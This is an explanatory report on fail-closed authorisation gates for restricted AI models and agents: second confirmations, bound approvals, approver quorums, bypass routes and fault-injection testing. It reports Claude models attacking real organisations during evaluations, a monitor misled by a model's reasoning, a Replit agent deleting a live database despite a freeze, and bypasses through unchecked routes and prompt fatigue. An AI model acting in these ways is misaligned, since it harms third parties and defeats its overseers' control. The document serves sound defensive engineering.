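# Fail-closed design for authentication-gated AI systems: what happens when a second confirmation fails or is bypassed

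## What an authentication-gated AI system is and what failing closed means

An authentication-gated AI system releases a capability or carries out an action only after checking who is asking and whether they are authorised. In 2026 several AI developers put such checks around their most capable models, largely because of what those models can do in computer security. Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that in April only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit such flaws, to a small group of vetted customers.

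### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a security researcher at a software company signs in to a restricted model with a hardware key. The system first authenticates the researcher, or verifies the claimed identity. It then authorises the session, or grants access to whatever that identity may use. A person can pass the identity check and still lack authorisation. For example, OpenAI tells members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme that they can remain identity-verified while their access is suspended.

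The researcher asks the model for a working exploit for a flaw in the company's own product, to find out how much damage an attacker could do. The request goes to the gate, the component that decides whether a request may proceed. For exploits, company policy requires a second confirmation, meaning a further check by another person, device or channel after the first authentication has succeeded. The gate holds the request and sends a prompt to a colleague's phone. If the colleague agrees, the gate receives a bound approval, which is valid for one exact action, for a limited time (here ten minutes) and for one use.

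Ten minutes pass without an answer from the colleague. The colleague may be on a plane, or the service that delivers the prompts may be down. A thief may also have taken over the researcher's session, and the colleague, knowing the researcher is on holiday, may have ignored the prompt. The gate can't distinguish between these cases because it receives no reply in any of them. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the gate does when no reply arrives.

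A system fails closed if it refuses the request whenever it cannot complete the check, and fails open if it lets the request through. A downgrade is a middle option in which the system serves the request with a less capable model or fewer permissions, so the researcher might get an explanation of the flaw but no working exploit. The operator may also provide an emergency override, which security staff often call break-glass access. This is a deliberate, recorded way to act without the normal confirmation. A bypass is reaching the capability by a route that has no check, or with a confirmation that should not have counted, for instance because the colleague tapped "approve" without reading the prompt.

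Whatever the gate does with a request, someone other than the requester should be told about it. A silent alert warns security staff without being visible to the person or AI agent making the request, so an intruder does not learn that anyone is watching. It goes to a named security officer, who must answer it, rather than to a shared mailbox. Alerts can still fail through fatigue or suppression. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention to alerts when there are too many or too many are false. Alert suppression is deliberately preventing an alert from reaching anyone or having any effect, most likely by an insider, someone with legitimate access who uses it against the organisation's rules. A partial defence against suppression is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm.

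These gates have three uses. One is to control access to a restricted model. At OpenAI, for example, even customers in the top access tier need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Another is to check each payment, deletion or message proposed by an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, before it happens. The third is to control which of a company's employees can access the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the company's other safeguards.

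### The 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for refusing when in doubt comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on controlling who may use what on a shared computer. Saltzer had published five design principles the year before, drawn from the Multics time-sharing system, as Smith (2012) recounts in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, and the tutorial extended the list to eight. It offered principles because nobody had a method for building a large system without flaws. A secure system aims to prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove it succeeds, its designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

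The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and grants it only under conditions the protection scheme identifies. The alternative is to grant access by default and identify the conditions for refusing it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965. They argued in part that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that it is safer to deny access to those objects by default.

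The other part concerns mistakes. An error in a mechanism that gives explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, while an error in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the software company keeps a list of approved users and an administrator misspells the researcher's name, the researcher cannot work and rings the help desk. If the company instead keeps a list of banned users and the administrator misspells one of their names, that person gets the exploit and nobody reports the mistake.

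A user who is refused access is likely to notice quickly. For example, in the OpenAI community forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a user reported on August 19 that their approved access had stopped working that day, after working the day before. The thread does not establish why.

There is better evidence that errors that allow too much go unreported. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran an AI agent on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The tools carry out any well-formed instruction, so a cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it even if the airline's written policy forbids the cancellation. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. When a tool enforces the policy itself,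 a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. The percentage will not carry over to other systems, because the results come from a single simulated business and concern airline rules, not identity checks, but the mechanism is the one that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

The same experiment also exposes a weakness in Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning. They could assume that a person who was wrongly refused would complain, but an AI agent may work around the refusal instead. Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools, and when a gate rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try another plan. One gate had a precision of only 5%, meaning that about one in twenty of its rejections was correct, and the researchers had to audit each gate to find this out. When the requester is software, an operator has to count and inspect refusals to find the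 mistaken ones.

### Three companion principles

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they distrusted proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A bypass through an unchecked route violates this principle. If the researcher's company reaches the restricted model through a web application, a programming interface and a cloud reseller, each route needs a gate, and a maintenance account that skips the prompt is a fourth route. Smith judged complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because in modern networks firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products share the decisions and no single point can judge a stream of traffic completely. His objection is weaker for a gate in front of one model or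 one set of tools, where the operator can at least list the routes.

The second confirmation is based on the principle of separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. Smith adds the safe with two padlocks that held a Titan II missile's launch codes. The protection lasts only while the keys are kept apart. If the researcher's phone receives both the sign-in code and the confirmation prompt, a thief who takes the phone gets both.

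Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse. A bound approval applies the same principle by permitting only one action, for only a few minutes. Least privilege matters most after the other safeguards have failed, because it limits what a wrongly admitted request can reach.

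Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles worked best as warnings, not absolute rules, and that a design which violates one deserves careful review. They also counted it as a security violation when an intruder prevents an authorised user from using information, so even by their definition refusing access is not always safe. They doubted that recording a breach could replace preventing it, because a clever attacker might undo both the damage and the record. Smith found in 2012 that event logging had since become an essential feature of every secure system, although the worry about an attacker who can reach the log applies equally to alerts.

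### "Fail-safe" on a door and in a computer

The word "fail-safe" has opposite meanings in related trades. Many office doors have an electric strike, a powered catch in the door frame that holds the latch. A fail-safe strike needs current to stay locked, so anyone can push the door open when the power goes out. A fail-secure strike needs current to unlock, so the door stays locked in a power cut, though people inside can usually still leave by working the lock by hand. During a fire, the fail-safe door lets occupants out and firefighters in, but it also lets in anyone else outside.

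To a locksmith, "safe" refers to the people in the building and "secure" to its contents. In computing, a fail-safe default protects the contents by refusing access. An engineer who asks for a "fail-safe" gate could therefore get either behaviour, depending on who builds it. Smith illustrates the computing principle with the back door of a shop, which nobody can open from outside but which has a panic lock that lets people out in an emergency. That door fits both meanings, but most gates on AI systems don't separate people going in from people coming out. This report therefore uses the term "fail closed", with "fail open" as its opposite.

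### Denying by default and failing closed

A system denies by default when it refuses a request because the check worked and found no rule granting access. It fails closed when it refuses because the check itself broke. The requester sees a refusal either way, but separate mechanisms produce it, and a system can have one without the other.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design of the first sort for AI agents, in which the rules are held on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. Each tool has a list of the roles that may use it. If a tool is missing from the policy, the policy's default applies, which is "deny" in the shipped configuration. The gate is working normally when it refuses such a request, because the policy contains no permission for it. Smith uses "deny by default" in this sense and treats it as a version of the 1975 principle limited to access control.

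For failing closed there is a formal statement in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which defines the gate as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the action the agent proposes, P is the agent's "passport" (a record of its identity, capabilities and limits), and Π is the set of policy rules. The function returns a decision D, which is allow, deny or escalate, and a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, with no AI model involved in reaching it. D must be "deny" if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable. Only the unavailable policy is a true case of failing closed, because a check that rejects an expired passport has worked and given a negative answer. The definition also requires that the action not run unless D is "allow". If the second confirmation counts as an escalation, the action therefore stays blocked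 during the researcher's ten minutes of silence, because nobody has changed "escalate" to "allow".

A system can have good rules and still fail open. A company can write a deny-by-default policy, which refuses everything it does not list, and a programmer can then wrap the policy lookup in an error handler that logs a timeout and lets the request proceed. An attacker who can make the lookup time out can then bypass the rules.

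Reddy and colleagues chose to make their gates fail open. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and allows the agent's action, because they did not want faults in the gates to block legitimate work. They added the gates to make an airline agent more reliable, and the gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. If one fails to block a bad action, the result is a wrong booking. But if a gate protecting a tool that writes exploits failed open, anyone who could crash the gate could use the tool.

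For the researcher's request, the possible outcomes of the second confirmation compare as follows.

| What happens | State of the check | Result in a system that denies by default and fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague declines | It worked, and the answer was no | Ordinary refusal |
| No rule lets this researcher request exploits | It worked, and found no permission | Refusal by default |
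| The prompt times out or the service is down | The gate could not complete it | Refusal because the system fails closed |
| The request takes a route without a gate | It never took place | The request goes through |
| The colleague approves a thief's request by mistake | It appeared to succeed | The request goes through |

Failing closed does not help in the last two rows, because either the request never reaches the gate or the gate receives an approval that looks valid. Protection in those cases has to come from the design of the confirmation and from people who find out afterwards.

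## How a second confirmation works and how it fails or is bypassed

A second confirmation protects the capability only if the system carries out the same action the colleague approved. Suppose the prompt on the colleague's phone reads "Approve request from security research?" and the gate applies a "yes" to whatever request is waiting in the researcher's session. An intruder in that session could wait for a legitimate request and replace it with a request to attack another company's product, which the colleague's "yes" would then approve. The procedure below prevents this by tying the approval to one exact action.

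### The confirmation step by step

1. **Fix the action.** The gate writes the request in a standard form: who is asking, which operation, on what object, with which parameters. Any later edit makes it a new request.
2. **Compute a digest.** A hash function turns the standard form A into a short fingerprint, h = H(A). A different action gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can in practice construct two actions that share one.
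3. **Ask the confirmer over a separate channel.** The gate sends the action, a one-time request number and an expiry time to a device that the requester does not control.
4. **Check the reply.** The gate verifies that the reply comes from an authorised confirmer other than the requester, that the digest matches, that the time has not run out, and that nobody has used the request number before.
5. **Evaluate the policy again**, with the rules and access rights in force at that moment.
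6. **Execute.** The gate marks the approval as used and releases the action in one indivisible operation. The tool that performs the action rejects anything that arrives without an approval for that digest.

If any step fails or produces no answer, the gate refuses.

Specifying the exact action is harder with AI agents than with ordinary software, because an agent can express one action in many ways. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) describes a gate built by his own company that reduces these variants to a single form. In his example, a plain-language request to deploy the payments service to production and two structured commands with different field names all produce the same digest. Without that reduction, a rule against changes to "production" would miss a command that uses "prod".

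Reducing requests to a standard form can also merge requests that should stay separate. In Fatmi's worked trace, an email whose text ends in a stray space gets the same digest as one without it. That is harmless in an email, but a trailing space in a file name can make it refer to a different file, so a colleague could approve deleting one file and the system could delete another. The standard form should merge only requests that have the same effect, and someone has to work out what that means for each tool.

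People can't tell from a digest what action it represents, so the colleague has to judge the text on the screen. The colleague's device should therefore compute the digest from that text. If the server supplies both the text and the digest, and the device sends the digest back without checking it, an attacker who controls the server can show the colleague one action and obtain approval for another.

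The prompt also has to state what the action will cause. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a traveller who pays for a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate and so loses $152. The traveller may agree to the flight without agreeing to the loss, so the paper's system asks about the loss separately. For the exploit request, the prompt might tell the colleague that the finished code will be saved in a folder that outside contractors can open.

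The one-time number lets the gate distinguish a new request from a repeat of an old one. If the researcher legitimately requests the same exploit on Monday and again on Thursday, both requests have the same digest. A gate that checked only the digest would have to refuse Thursday's request or accept Monday's approval twice. The gate must also mark the approval as used and release the action in a single step, because otherwise two copies of a request that arrive at the same instant could both pass before the approval is marked. Fatmi tested this by sending a million duplicates of one request through 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice.

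### Why an approval should not authorise the action by itself

The colleague's "yes" should not be treated as the permission or used to skip step 5, because of how the gate is defined. *Before the Tool Call* requires the gate to have five properties: determinism, completeness (every valid input gets a decision), failing closed, non-bypassability (no action runs without an "allow") and auditability (every decision leaves a signed record).

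The gate can be bypassed unless the software that runs the agent calls it before every action. The paper states this as an assumption, and the algorithm does not guarantee it. Anyone who controls that software can skip the gate.

The algorithm checks the passport, the capability, the policy, the strength of the identity check and each rule before it checks whether a person must approve, so a colleague is never asked to approve something that a rule forbids. However, it has no step that turns "escalate" into permission once the colleague agrees. The need for approval is a setting in the agent's passport, and none of the algorithm's inputs records the colleague's answer. Because the algorithm is deterministic, running it again on the same inputs returns "escalate" again. The reference software does not implement the missing step, so each company that needs human approval writes its own code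 for it.

Fatmi closes the gap by adding the state of the system, S, to the inputs:

B(A, P, S) → {permit, defer, deny}

Here A is the action in standard form and P is the policy. A deferred action waits for the colleague's approval. When the colleague approves, the system records the approval in S and evaluates B again, and the action runs only if the new result is "permit". Suppose the company suspends the researcher's access in the sixth minute and the colleague, unaware of this, approves in the eighth. The system refuses because the second evaluation takes the suspension into account. If approval alone were enough, the system would write the exploit.

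A "permit" decision can become outdated while the action waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) attaches a version number, called an epoch, to an agent's current permissions. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which moves the epoch to 42. The component next to the broker compares the numbers, rejects the order and requires a complete new authorisation. A system that withdraws permissions only when a policy changes would have let the order through, because nobody had edited a policy.

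Approvals can also lapse while the agent's general authority stays the same. Shajari describes an agent with a $10,000 limit per order that places an $8,000 order after a compliance officer clears it. If the officer withdraws the clearance, neither the limit nor the epoch changes, so he proposes another version number for the conditions behind individual approvals. His prototype, a simulated trading system, implements the epoch but not this addition. In his design, "hold" and "escalate" never permit an action, and a component that cannot obtain current version numbers within a set time must deny the action or restart the authorisation. The version check and the action must form one transaction, because authority could otherwise change between them, even if the check comes just before the action.

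Asking again after every change trains people to approve without reading. Wang and colleagues try to keep the approvals that a change doesn't affect. If a user has approved flights for two passengers and then changes the date for one of them, their system discards the approval for that passenger's flight and keeps the other. They report safer actions and more completed tasks with three AI models on simulated airline and retail work. The method needs a reliable map of which details depend on which. That is feasible for flights, but changing the target of an exploit request changes the meaning of everything else in it, so the gate should discard the whole approval.

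### What each failure looks like at the gate

| Failure | What the gate receives | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A valid "no" | Refuse and close the request; do not pass it to another approver in search of a "yes" |
| Timeout | Nothing before the expiry time | Refuse, and ignore an answer that arrives later |
| Unreachable service | A connection error | Refuse and tell the operators; do not switch to a weaker channel |
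| Malformed reply | An answer with missing or wrong fields | Refuse and keep the reply for inspection |
| Expired approval | A valid "yes" that came too late | Refuse and require a new request |
| Reused approval | A valid "yes" with a spent request number | Refuse and alert security, since someone may be replaying it |
| Changed action | A "yes" whose digest does not match | Refuse and seek approval for the new action |
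| Changed policy or access | A valid "yes" to an action now forbidden | Refuse when the policy is evaluated again |
| Approval under pressure | A valid "yes" | The gate cannot tell; the prompt has to prevent it |

Whether the requester then gets a weaker model, a locked account or just an error message is a separate decision.

Malformed input deserves its own row because attackers send it on purpose. *Before the Tool Call* tested its gate in a public contest in which participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make forbidden transfers. The gate denied 173 requests because their fields were missing or had the wrong type, and 150 of these came at the hardest level. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost anything, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 did, but that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero. The contest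 showed that persuading the model does not change the gate's decisions, but it did not test whether the gate can tell good transfers from bad ones.

Fatmi's own tests cover several other rows. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, his gate denied or deferred the action every time. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. He also tried calling a tool directly, reaching it through different client software and reusing an old approval, 10,000 times each, and every attempt failed.

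He also defines coverage as the share of execution attempts that either had a valid approval or did not run, and he measured 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid approval. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test injected, but a gate that fails closed should refuse in those cases.

No check on the reply can catch an approval given under pressure, because the right person did approve the right action. Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes an attacker who had a contractor's password and tried repeatedly to sign in. Each attempt sent the contractor a prompt, and the contractor eventually accepted one. Repeated prompts aren't always necessary, since Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval prompt on the first try.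 An attacker who had 100 employees' passwords and sent each employee one prompt could expect about one acceptance.

Number matching prevents users from approving a sign-in with a reflexive tap. The sign-in screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone, so someone who did not start the sign-in does not have the number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended it in 2022 for organisations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and Microsoft made it compulsory for prompts in its Authenticator app in 2023. Number matching does not stop an attacker who phones the victim, poses as the help desk and reads the number out.

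Number matching needs adapting when a colleague confirms the researcher's request. The number appears on the researcher's screen and the colleague has the phone, so the researcher has to pass the number on. If the researcher sends it by chat, a thief who controls the researcher's session can send it too, so the colleague should call the researcher on a phone number already on file. The gate should also limit how many prompts one request can generate, and the prompt should have an "I did not expect this" button that is as easy to press as "approve".

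### How many approvers to require

Requiring two approvers makes a wrongful approval less likely and a missing answer more likely. A k-of-n rule, under which any k of n named people must agree, lets the operator trade one risk against the other. If each person is independently compromised with probability p, the chance that an attacker controls at least k of them is

P(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

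where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The same formula gives the chance that enough people are available, with the probability a that each one answers in place of p. With illustrative values of p = 0.01 and a = 0.95, two-of-two gives 0.01² = 0.0001 for wrongful approval and 0.95² = 0.9025 for availability. For two-of-three the sums are

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993

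| Rule | Wrongful approval | Enough approvers available | Wrongful approval with a 0.001 common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0110 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.9025 | 0.0011 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.993 | 0.0013 |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

When two approvers must both confirm a request, a gate that fails closed refuses almost one honest request in ten because an approver doesn't answer. Adding a third approver and requiring any two to confirm reduces this to about one in 140. It also triples the chance of a wrongful approval, but that chance remains small. For most operators, two-of-three looks clearly better.

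The last column undermines much of this precision. Suppose the probability that a single event compromises every approver is c = 0.001. An intruder might take over the company-wide sign-in service, or an administrator might register new phones in all the approvers' names. The total risk becomes c + (1 − c) · P(k, n, p). Here c is ten times the two-of-two risk and more than three times the two-of-three risk, and adding approvers cannot bring the total below 0.001. With two-of-two, halving c cuts the total from 0.0011 to 0.0006. An operator therefore gains more from giving approvers separate sign-in systems, hardware keys and managers than from adding approvers. Two copies of the same AI model also make a poor pair of approvers, because an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

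AI companies use such rules for their model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among its security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes multi-party approval for access to storage that contains weights, with time limits on that access. Neither company gives the figures an outsider would need to estimate c.

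Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets out a two-person check for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a camera image. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule fails closed, because no action may follow if only one person is available. It allows an exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The check guards against false matches rather than intruders, but like other second confirmations, it adds less protection when both checks are likely to fail together. For example, two officers who compare the same blurred pair of photographs are likely to make the same mistake.

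### Bypass: routes without a check

These calculations assume that the request reaches the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access, so it fails when any route to the capability is unchecked. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how that happens without anyone defeating a confirmation.

Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, says a small group in a private online forum got into the model through a vendor's environment the same day and used it regularly afterwards, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. The group provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's practices, and it still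 had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the launch.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web adds the company's statement that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that environment. The details therefore rest mainly on what Bloomberg saw and what one unnamed person told it. If they are right, the vendor's environment admitted people without checking that each was authorised for this model, so the careful vetting of approved customers did not protect this route. The environment would also have relied partly on outsiders not knowing its location, which violates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a design should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it.

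In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet. In these exercises a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the boundary existed only in the prompts, which told the model it had no internet access. The machines, supplied by an outside partner, did have access, and neither company knew. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models attacked the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

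No control at the network's edge enforced what the prompt stated. Anthropic named checks that could have caught the error, including validating every path to the internet before the evaluation and monitoring the evaluation live. It conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. In its own evaluations, a classifier blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

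The review had a similar gap. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, but it missed a set of others. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found while assembling records for an outside investigator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. An audit for bypasses has to start from what the network permits, because a list of the routes people believe exist will omit any they have forgotten.

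The later account also weakens the case for relying on a model's own restraint instead of a gate. Anthropic first wrote that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and it regrets making such strong claims about their beliefs. One model stopped when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

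A second confirmation is not independent if the reviewer sees only the requester's explanation, because the same error can mislead both. In Anthropic's tests, one new AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning also convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

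In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but this freeze was only an instruction. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

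The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed deletion. If the database had rejected deletions without a bound approval, the agent's misjudgement would have produced an error message. Masad's separation of the databases works in the same way, because it removes the agent's access to the data instead of repeating the instruction. Any stated restriction can be tested by identifying which component would block the agent if it tried to violate the restriction, and in this case no component would have.

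### Why error paths fail open, and how to test them

A gate that covers every route can still let requests through when something behind it breaks. Programmers write and test the normal path first because users see it every day, while the code for a lost connection may first run during a real outage. Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed data systems. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 92% resulted from wrong handling of errors that the software had detected and signalled. In 35% of the 48, the mistake was trivial, such as an error handler that was empty, only wrote to the log, or contained a note to finish it later. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the 48.

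Those were outages and data losses, not failures of access control, so the percentages do not apply to gates, though the same coding habit does affect them. A handler that only logs a failed policy lookup lets the request proceed. A variable that starts as "allowed" and changes only when the check returns "no" has the same effect. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its Top 10:2025, a standard list of web security risks, and includes failing open in that category. It also advises undoing the whole transaction when an error interrupts it. For a gate, this means an action interrupted partway must not resume on an old approval.

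Some gates are deliberately configured to fail open. The specification in *Before the Tool Call* lets operators choose this during development or migration and records the choice in the log. Faramesh has a "shadow mode" that evaluates and records decisions without enforcing them. These options help a company introduce a gate without stopping work, but they are dangerous if left on in normal operation, because ordinary requests succeed either way and users have no reason to report a problem.

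The way to find out is fault injection, which means breaking parts of the system on purpose and watching what happens. A test for a confirmation gate can run as follows, in a copy of the system and with a harmless action in place of the restricted one:

1. List everything the gate depends on: the sign-in service, the policy store, the service that delivers prompts, the record of used approvals, the signing keys, the clock and the log.
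2. Send a request that satisfies every rule and has a valid approval, and confirm that it succeeds. Without this control, a later refusal might come from an ordinary rule and prove nothing about the fault.
3. Break one dependency and send an equivalent new request. Repeat with the dependency stopped, slower than the time limit, returning nonsense and returning old data.
4. Check for refusal at the tool itself. An error message on the requester's screen does not prove that the action did not run.
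5. Restore the dependency and watch the queue. Requests that stalled during the fault must not execute on approvals that have since expired.
6. Repeat the tests during start-up, recovery and maintenance, on every route to the capability, and after each new release.

Testing different kinds of faults is more useful than repeating the same one. Stopping the policy store 200 times mostly exercises the same few lines of code, whereas a slow reply and a garbled one may each reach a handler that nobody has ever run. Clock faults are easy to overlook. If an attacker or a fault sets the clock back an hour, an expired ten-minute approval becomes valid again.

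Before testing the log, operators need to decide whether the gate may answer before its record is stored. In *Before the Tool Call*, the gate signs its record before it answers but writes it to storage afterwards, to save about nine milliseconds. If the gate crashed between answering and writing, the action would have run without a stored record, despite the requirement that every decision produce one. An operator might accept that risk for a routine database query, but when the request is for a working exploit or a copy of the model weights, the gate should wait until the record is stored and refuse if the write fails.

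## What the system does after a failed confirmation

When the colleague's ten minutes run out, the gate blocks the exploit request. The researcher's session is still open and other work may be running in it, so the operator has to decide what else should change. The table compares five responses. A system can combine them, for instance by refusing individual requests and locking the account after several suspicious ones.

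| Response | What the requester sees | What stays possible | How normal service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An error for this request | Everything else the account may do | A new request receives a valid confirmation |
| Hold until confirmed | A notice that the request is waiting | Work that does not depend on the request | The confirmer answers before the deadline; after that, the hold becomes a refusal |
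| Downgrade | An answer from a weaker model, or fewer tools | Ordinary tasks | The requester passes the missing check, sometimes after a new application |
| Stop safely | A report of where the task stopped | A few actions that leave things in a safe state | A person inspects the state and authorises a restart |
| Lock out | A failed sign-in or a suspended account | Nothing that needs the account | The requester goes through a separate recovery procedure |

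### Refusing and holding

A refusal suits a colleague's clear "no", while a hold suits a request that has passed every other check and only lacks an answer.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) builds this distinction into a gate for robots that a language model directs. A human operator signs a "mission" that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The gate first checks the signature, expiry time, robot's identity and action, and rejects the action if any of these is wrong. It then counts approvals, and if some are missing it asks for more instead of rejecting the action. Moving along a public corridor may need one approval, entering a restricted area two, and disabling a safety interlock a larger quorum.

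A system can also hold a model's unfinished answer or an agent's proposed action for review, and the reviewer doesn't have to be a person. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a classifier monitors the internal activity of two GPT-5.6 models and can pause a suspect response, which a separate reasoning model then releases or withholds. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI is urging security customers who use its coding agent, Codex, to switch from full-access mode to one that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before they run.

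A hold that waits for a person is useful only if someone can answer in time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) lets a system request review only when a qualified reviewer can finish before the deadline, given the queue and the workload. Otherwise the system postpones the action or stops, and it never approves automatically. If one reviewer has 60 requests waiting and each takes two minutes, a new request with a ten-minute deadline can't be reviewed in time. The gate should refuse it immediately and give the reason.

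### Why good scores cannot make up for a failed check

An operator who wants fewer refusals might let other evidence replace the missing answer. The researcher has a hardware key, a familiar laptop and three years without an incident, so perhaps the colleague's silence should not matter much. Zabolotnii's rule excludes this kind of trade:

Permit(z, o, η) = [δ = act] ∧ [g₁(z, o, η) = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ(z, o, η) = 1]

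Here z is the state of the system, o is the agent's output, η is the evidence so far, and δ is the next step the workflow has selected. Each g is a mandatory check, which Zabolotnii calls a gate. It returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and ⊥ for "unknown". The symbol ∧ means "and", so the action runs only if the workflow has reached the point of acting and every check has returned 1. If a confirmation times out, its check returns ⊥, which blocks the action just as a 0 would. The policy may leave out a check that does not apply, but only if it records why.

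The alternative adds up risk signals mᵢ with weights wᵢ and permits the action while the total stays below a threshold τ:

Permit(z, o) if w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ < τ

Zabolotnii found this rule in the introductory documentation of a company that sells evaluation tools. The documentation's example quarantines a message when the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for someone's credentials adds only 0.38 to the sum, so it is not quarantined if the other two probabilities are low.

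He compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. With the published example weights and threshold, the score rule allowed 56 of the 63 faulty actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. After he tuned it with hindsight, it gave the same result in every case as the rule that requires every check to pass.

He also proves that if the signals are yes-or-no and each one appears alone in at least one case, the rules agree exactly when τ is no larger than the smallest weight. This is the only case in which every warning can reach the threshold and block by itself. A score is therefore safe here only when it behaves like a list of mandatory checks, so an operator may as well use the list directly.

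Neither the conjunction nor the tuned score can respond to a fault that no check on the list detects. On 124 further cases, which another company's AI model wrote without seeing the rules, each let through 35 of the 79 faults. All these cases are synthetic, so the results can be used to compare the rules but not to estimate how often either would fail in a real company.

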